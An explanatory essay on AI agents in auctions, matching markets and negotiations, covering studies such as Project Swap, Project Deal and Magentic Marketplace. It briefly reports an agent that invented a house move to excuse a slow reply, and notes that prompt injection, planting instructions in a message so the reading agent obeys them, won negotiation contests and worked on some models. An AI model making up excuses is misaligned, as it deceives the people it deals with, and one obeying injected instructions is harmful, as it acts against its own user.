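| "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay" | $3.20 | $1.95 |
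| Advice to consider the worst case | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Advice to consider what opponents will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| A risk-averse personality | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Facts about the auction rule improved bids, while advice to think harder did little or made them worse. The two improvements are statistically borderline after correcting for the 20 kinds of text tested. Bids improved after agents read the sentence about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans they then wrote repeated its point. An agent's explanation is therefore a poor test of whether a rule is working. More capable models already bid close to their values, so such text can improve their bids less.

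### Deferred acceptance

Many markets do not use prices to decide who gets what. Schools choose among pupils, for example, and hospitals among trainee doctors. Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed for such markets, works as follows when job seekers do the proposing:

1. Each job seeker applies to its favourite company.
2. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others.
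3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and a company may drop its current applicant for a better one.
4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional matches become final.

If everyone reports honestly, the result is stable, meaning no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to their current partners.

The rule makes honesty a dominant strategy only for the proposing side. Applicants lose nothing by trying a long shot first, because the companies lower on their list have not yet made final decisions. But a company can gain by lying. Suppose Ann prefers company X and Ben prefers company Y, while X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ann. With honest reports, Ann gets X, Ben gets Y, and both companies get their second choice. If X falsely declares Ann unacceptable, she applies to Y, and Y drops Ben for her. Ben then applies to X, so X gets its first choice. No stable mechanism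 can make honesty a dominant strategy for both sides.

### Matching markets run by agents

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five agents on each side. It compared free negotiation with five matching rules, using three cover stories (jobs, high schools and nurseries) and five sets of preferences. Each combination had 100 trials. Every agent knew all the others' preferences, which makes strategic lying easier.

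| Rule | How it works | Can a proposer gain by lying? | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Matches stay provisional until the end | No | Mostly close to 100% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Proposers choose in random order | No | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Proposers trade their priorities | No | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Gives up some stability to give proposers better matches | Sometimes | Mostly lower than under deferred acceptance |
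| Boston mechanism | Matches become final at once | Yes | Low |

The agents reported their preferences honestly more often than people did. With two sets of preferences that earlier researchers had tested on human subjects, 95% of agents reported honestly under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% of people. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, the figures were 87% and about 70%. Unlike people, the agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, the only one of the two rules that guarantees no one can gain by misreporting.

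Agents sometimes named a rule or its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. The high rates may therefore reflect textbook knowledge that would not help with an unfamiliar rule. Knowing the theory also helps agents exploit weak rules. Agents that lied about their preferences often got better partners under the Boston mechanism, where a proposer rejected by its first choice can lose its second choice too, but lying often backfired under the efficiency-adjusted version.

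Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When a program paired agents at random to negotiate, the rate was at most 60% in any setting. Agents who could choose whom to talk to did better, reaching 99–100% in three settings, but their rate was below 70% in most settings.

A matching passed the welfare test if no proposer could have had a better partner without leaving another proposer worse off. Random serial dictatorship passed in at least 99% of trials in every setting, compared with at most 46% for randomly paired negotiation. Top trading cycles also passes in theory, but misreported preferences pushed its pass rate below 50% in some job markets.

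The comparison favours the matching rules because agents on both sides had to make decisions when they negotiated, whereas the rules used the accepting side's true preferences. Hoshino and colleagues therefore did not test whether companies' agents would lie under deferred acceptance, where lying can get them a better match.

### When more information blocks trade

Information design is the choice of what each participant learns before acting. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in the same markets under different disclosure rules. In one experiment, a double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. The program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the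 asking price.

Under coarse disclosure, agents saw only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, they also saw the exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that five of the models achieved.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
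| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Honest bidding is not a dominant strategy in this auction, because a trader's own price affects what it pays or receives. Suppose a buyer values a good at 80 and the seller's cost is 30. If neither knows the other's number, a greedy price could easily lose the trade, so the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask for 40. They trade halfway between, at 55, and share a gain of 50. If both know both numbers, the buyer may bid 35 because the seller would still profit at that price, and the seller may ask for 75 because the buyer would still profit. The bid is then below the asking price, so no trade takes place and the whole gain is lost.

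With full information, both traders submitting the same price is a Nash equilibrium for any price between 30 and 80. The buyer prefers a low price and the seller a high one, as in the game Bach or Stravinsky, and they cannot talk before choosing.

The agents' prices fit this explanation. Under full disclosure, sellers asked for larger markups over their costs in all ten models, and buyers offered less in nine. The resulting pairs could still have produced over 99% of the possible gain, so agents lost money because of incompatible prices rather than bad pairings. The losses were greatest where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a large gain to divide. Combinations of different models also did worse under full disclosure, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

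More information helped in other settings, though not for every model. When two agents traded two kinds of goods and could talk, full disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gain from 98% to 91% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten kinds of goods, beneficial trades were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

Disclosure also changed how the agents split the gain. When one agent could name a price and the other could only accept or refuse, GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first took 69% of the gain under coarse disclosure and 97% under full disclosure.

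One solution is to give the exact values only to a mediator. In a further test, a mediator that had these values and was told to maximise the total gain came close to the maximum. But the researchers supplied the true values. In a real market, the mediator would usually depend on the agents to report them, and agents might gain by lying.

All ten models used low reasoning effort. Erdogan and colleagues did not measure how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same market again, so the small drop for Claude Sonnet 5 is less reliable than the large drops for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

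### An auction for the next word

In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) designed an auction in which bidders' models jointly write a text. In their example, an airline and a hotel both want to shape an advertisement for holidays in Hawaii. Each supplies a language model and a single bid. A language model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. The auction combines the two models' probabilities, picks a token and repeats.

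A simple way to combine them is to weight each model by its bid:

combined probability = (b₁p₁ + b₂p₂) ÷ (b₁ + b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the bids and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give a token. Suppose the next word is either "Fly" or "Stay". The airline's model gives "Fly" 80%, the hotel's gives it 10%, and they bid 3 and 1. The combined probability of "Fly" is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 62.5%.

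A higher bid must always move the generated text towards the bidder's preference. Otherwise, an advertiser that cared more could do better by bidding less, and bids would no longer reflect how much each advertiser cared. Dütting and colleagues prove that any auction meeting two conditions is strategically equivalent to one in which higher bids always help. A bidder must pay more exactly when the result is closer to what it wants, and whether a higher bid helps must not depend on the other bids.

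The payment works as in a second-price auction. Suppose the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "Fly" if the number is below the combined probability. If it draws 0.4, the airline needed to bid only 0.75 to get "Fly", so it pays 0.75 instead of its bid of 3. If it draws 0.05, "Fly" would have won even with a bid of zero, so the airline pays nothing. If it draws 0.7, the airline would have needed to bid 6, so the word is "Stay" and the airline pays nothing.

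This design needs only comparisons in which the advertiser's preference is clear, not a price for every possible text, which language models do not provide. For example, if a bidder's model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, it is unclear whether the bidder would prefer 50% and 50% or 80% and 20%, but the auction does not depend on the answer. Some other ways of combining the models, such as averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, do not guarantee that a higher bid helps the bidder.

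The guarantee covers only the bid, not the model the airline supplies. If the airline supplied a model that always chose "Fly", the combined probability would rise to 77.5%, closer to the 80% it really wants, although it would pay more on average. Dütting and colleagues consider it impractical to steer a whole text this way. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) raises the practical objection that advertisers must express a preference for every token, and proposes that they bid on the finished text instead.

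### Equal budgets

Auctions normally favour whoever has the most money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes giving every user's agent the same amount of virtual currency and auctioning shared resources among the agents. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division fair if it passed an "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer another person's resources and leftover currency to their own.

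Agents given equal amounts of currency can still differ in how well they spend it. If one user's agent pays too much for computing time early on, that user may end up envying everyone else. The envy test also depends on each agent having correct information about what its user wants.

Bidding is also more complicated, because the argument for honest bids in a second-price auction assumes that unspent money keeps its value. If leftover currency were worthless, an agent that wanted only one item would bid its entire budget, however little it valued the item. Even if the currency could be saved, an agent with a limited budget would have to weigh each purchase against later ones, so honest bidding in each auction would no longer be a dominant strategy. A user could also double their budget by registering twice.

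### What the proofs assume

The standard proofs assume that each participant has fixed preferences, but a language model's behaviour can change with wording that should not matter. Hoshino and colleagues tested agents under three cover stories, a job market and two school markets, with the same preferences and rules. Agents reported their preferences less honestly in the job market, mainly because of GPT-5.2. Matches were efficient in 60% of trials there, compared with 67% in the two school markets. A strategy-proof rule removes an agent's reason to lie, but the agent may still misunderstand the rule or its user's wishes.

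Many agents also send free text, which can influence whoever evaluates it. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) considers a language model that reads advisers' reports, acts on them and then grades them to determine payment. A persuasive report could raise its own grade. Della Penna proposes letting a report influence the decision but basing the adviser's payment on evidence the report cannot affect, such as hidden tests or later audits.

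Della Penna also calculates how much a report can influence its own grade before the incentive for honesty disappears. If the payment can vary with the grade by up to L, and a report can shift the probabilities of its own grades by up to ε, the advantage of honest advice shrinks by at most 2Lε. For example, if honesty earns 10 more on average and L is 50, an ε of 0.05 can remove half of that advantage, and an ε of 0.1 can remove all of it. Raising the payments does not help, because L rises in proportion.

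In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, about 40% of plans were word-for-word duplicates of another plan by the same model with the same instructions and value. Honest bidding is still the best strategy against such rivals in a second-price auction, but in a double auction, copies of a model that all demand too much will all fail to trade.

Strategy-proofness also does not protect an auction from bidders who act together. If one owner controls the bidders with values of 90 and 65 in the first example, withdrawing the second bid lowers the price from 65 to 40. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* proves that under an obviously strategy-proof rule, no group can misreport in a way that makes every member better off. This result does not rule out the owner's strategy, because the second bidder gains nothing and the owner cares only about the bidders' combined profit.

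## Project Swap: agents that trade for people

Auction and matching rules can make it safe for an agent to report its user's preferences honestly, but the agent may not know what those preferences are. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents had only a short chat to learn them.

Anthropic employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. An agent running on Claude then traded for each of them on an open trading floor, where it could pitch the book, haggle and make deals with other people's agents. The goal was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy.

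### How well the agents knew their people

When agents trade for money, prices give a rough measure of how well each one did, but a book swap has no prices. An agent can also make a trade it considers excellent and end up with a book its person will never read. Anthropic therefore asked participants to rank ten books by interest, and compared each ranking with the one the agent produced for that person.

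Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents agreed with their people about which book was better in 61% of them, or about 27. Random rankings would agree on half. Anthropic calls the agents' result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent choosing between two of the books would still pick the wrong one almost two times in five. How much that matters depends on which pairs it gets wrong, because confusing someone's fifth and sixth choices counts the same in this measure as confusing their first and last.

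A swap can disappoint people because the agents misjudged what people wanted or because they missed good trades. Comparing three outcomes can separate these losses. Suppose the best possible allocation of books would give a group 100 points of enjoyment, perfect trading based on the agents' beliefs would give it 80, and the actual trades give it 75. Missing information about what people want then accounts for 20 of the 25 lost points, and poor trading accounts for the other 5.

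Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their participants. Better haggling cannot fix this. For example, an agent that knows its user likes history, but not that she is tired of reading about wars, may swap her cookbook for an account of Napoleon's campaigns. A longer interview would help, as would letting the agent check with her before closing the deal.

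Anthropic also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Anthropic had already seen signs of this in an earlier experiment with money.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and bargained on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and could not consult their users once trading began.

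The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then exchanged the actual goods. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Some errors came from how little the agents knew. One agent judged its user's taste very well but did not know what he owned, and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move that it had made up.

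Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The table shows the estimated advantage of having Opus.

| Measure | Advantage of Opus over Haiku |
|---|---|
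| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

By contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers with aggressive agents did not pay less. With only 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, so its evidence that instructions don't matter is weaker than its evidence that the model does.

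### Who loses with a weaker agent

A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller without making the trade more valuable. Much of what people gained from having Opus therefore came from the people with Haiku, who hardly noticed. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

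Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming-game experiments, suggests in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) that people did not notice the disadvantage because they could not see the deals they might have had. This explanation fits ordinary markets, where people see only one set of results, better than it fits Project Deal. Participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four runs before they answered, although they did not know which model had produced which. The disadvantage was hard to spot even with this comparison, possibly because a few dollars per item mattered less to people than which items they ended up with.

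Having no agent could also become a disadvantage. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or academic papers. The assistants favoured descriptions written by language models over those written by people, and did so more than human judges did. So someone who writes their own sales pitch could be passed over before any bargaining starts.

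*Virtual Agent Economies* warns that markets of this kind could worsen inequality. In Project Deal, better agents got better prices, which supports the first step of that argument. But Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the project does not show that inequality would grow. That would be more likely if wealthier people could buy better agents and use the gains to buy even better ones.

### Warm and aggressive negotiators

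Instructions seem to matter more when people compete to write them. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a contest in which entrants from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent. The agents then played each other in a round-robin tournament with over 180,000 negotiations.

Warmer agents did better than ruthless ones, contrary to what many entrants expected. Aggressive agents sometimes got excellent terms, but they more often reached no deal. For example, if each deal is worth 100 points in total, an aggressive agent that takes 70 points but closes only 60% of its negotiations averages 42, while a warm agent that takes 50 and closes 90% averages 45.

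Aggression brought no overall advantage in either the contest or Project Deal. Their findings differ on whether style matters, and the settings may explain why. Contest entrants competed on their prompts, so they had reason to try extreme and elaborate ones. Project Deal's participants gave instructions for trades with colleagues, and a buyer whose bid failed could look for another seller.

Tactics other than warmth also worked. MIT Sloan reports that having an agent reason step by step before it replied could be highly effective, and so could prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into a message so that the agent reading it obeys them. A high score in the contest therefore does not always reflect skill at finding deals that suit both sides.

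### Offers from many businesses

Real shoppers also have to find sellers and compare their offers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studies this in a simulated market where assistants acting for consumers search for, message and pay agents acting for businesses.

The best models came close to the maximum possible welfare, but only when the search tool worked ideally. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. Resistance to manipulation varied between models, and some, including GPT-4o, were vulnerable to prompt injection.

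The preference for first offers differs from the failure in Project Swap. An assistant could know exactly what its user wants and still take a poor offer because it stopped looking. The user could tell it to collect several offers before choosing, but as long as most assistants took the first offer, businesses would still have a reason to spend money on speed instead of quality. All the models in these tests are old, so current assistants may compare offers more carefully.

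### Choosing an agent is also a game

Yale University has analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which gets the best results and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner. Even the winner might not be the best choice for every user, because an agent's results depend on the agents it negotiates with.

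In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this choice as a game that users play before any agent starts to bargain. Each user picks a model, a prompt and a set of tools. Each user's payoff is what they can expect from the agents' interaction, minus the cost of their agent. Researchers use the same metagame to rate agents, but here the players are the users affected by the results.

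In one example, two users each choose whether their agent will negotiate in free-form language or in a structured format. The first user has a powerful model and prefers free-form language. The second has a cheaper model and prefers the structured format. If the formats differ, the agents misunderstand each other and both users lose.

| | Second user: free-form | Second user: structured |
|---|---|---|
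| **First user: free-form** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **First user: structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

As in Bach or Stravinsky, each user's best choice depends on what the other picks.

Project Deal's prices suggest a more competitive version of the game. Having Opus shifted the price by about $2.50 in its user's favour, whether the user was buying or selling. Suppose a stronger model also costs its user $1 more per trade. The next table shows how much each user would gain or lose compared with a trade between two weaker agents.

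| | Other picks weaker | Other picks stronger |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick weaker** | $0, $0 | −$2.50, +$1.50 |
| **Pick stronger** | +$1.50, −$2.50 | −$1, −$1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which picking the stronger model is defecting. If both users pick it, their price advantages cancel out and each user is $1 worse off, while the company that sells the models keeps the $2. The example ignores the extra deals that Opus agents completed, which could be worth more than the added cost if they gave people things they wanted.

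### The case for mediating the choice

CoopEval's mediators play a game for agents that delegate to them. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator, such as the platform that hosts a market, should act earlier, by influencing which agents people deploy.

The simplest way is to ban some options. In the main example, two users' agents bargain over a contract. Each user chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second user can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Expensive models and the tool both increase the total gain, but the tool also gives the second user a larger share. Whatever the other user chooses, the first is better off with the cheap model, and the second is better off with the cheap model and the tool.

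| Choices | First user | Second user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with tool (what users choose) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool (what users choose if the tool is banned) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both users would be better off with expensive models and no tool, but neither has a reason to switch alone. Banning the tool raises the total even further, but the second user ends up with 3.85 instead of 3.90, a small loss that gives them a reason to oppose the ban.

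A mediator can also promise payments. In the example with two formats, it could offer a bonus of 8 to any user who picks free-form language when the other picks structure. Free-form language is then the best choice for each user whatever the other does, so both pick it and the mediator never has to pay. But the first user gets 5 and the second gets 3, so the mediator has in effect decided who gets the better deal. Choosing the format by coin flip, as with the concerts in Bach or Stravinsky, is fairer because each user gets 4 on average.

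Another option is to control what users know before they choose. More information is not always better, since exact values made agents trade less in the double auction run by Erdogan and colleagues.

Madmon and Tennenholtz tested bans and payments on a payoff table built from recorded bargaining between 13 models, all now old. In the only equilibrium without a mediator, the user who made the first offer picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other picked Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both users to Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers if both users followed the recommendation, raised it by 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original payoff.

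The 11% gain in the first result required excluding an old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stayed available, a second equilibrium appeared in which both users picked it and did worse than with no restriction. Madmon and Tennenholtz could spot this because they had the whole payoff table. A real platform could easily miss it, because it would have to estimate the table for models that change every few months and for users who want different things.

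### Freedom to choose and the power of platforms

One objection to mediation is that users will drop agents that serve them poorly on their own, while a mediator may ban something useful. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can do harm and want ways to identify the markets that need it. Project Deal weakens the objection, because people will not drop a weak agent if they cannot tell that it is weak. Even well-informed users can be stuck, as in the contract example, where neither user gains by switching alone.

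A ban also takes away a person's freedom to decide who represents them. Someone may prefer an agent because it protects their privacy or they trust the company behind it, and a payoff table is likely to omit such reasons. Vouchers and recommendations leave every agent available, though a large enough discount leaves people with less money little practical choice. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest one possible safeguard, requiring that no user end up worse off, which would rule out the ban on the price tool.

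The mediator's own interests are harder to deal with. The restriction to Gemini models raised welfare in the test, but Google would have a reason to impose it even if it helped no one. A platform that supplies the agents for both sides could also set the terms on which they trade and judge any complaints.

Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He argues for dividing these powers among different institutions, as markets already do, and asks whether a person harmed by an outcome could reach someone with the authority to correct it. Under this division, the company that sells the agents would not also decide which ones people may use. An independent body could test agents on the same trades and publish the price differences, giving people with weaker agents a comparison they cannot make themselves.
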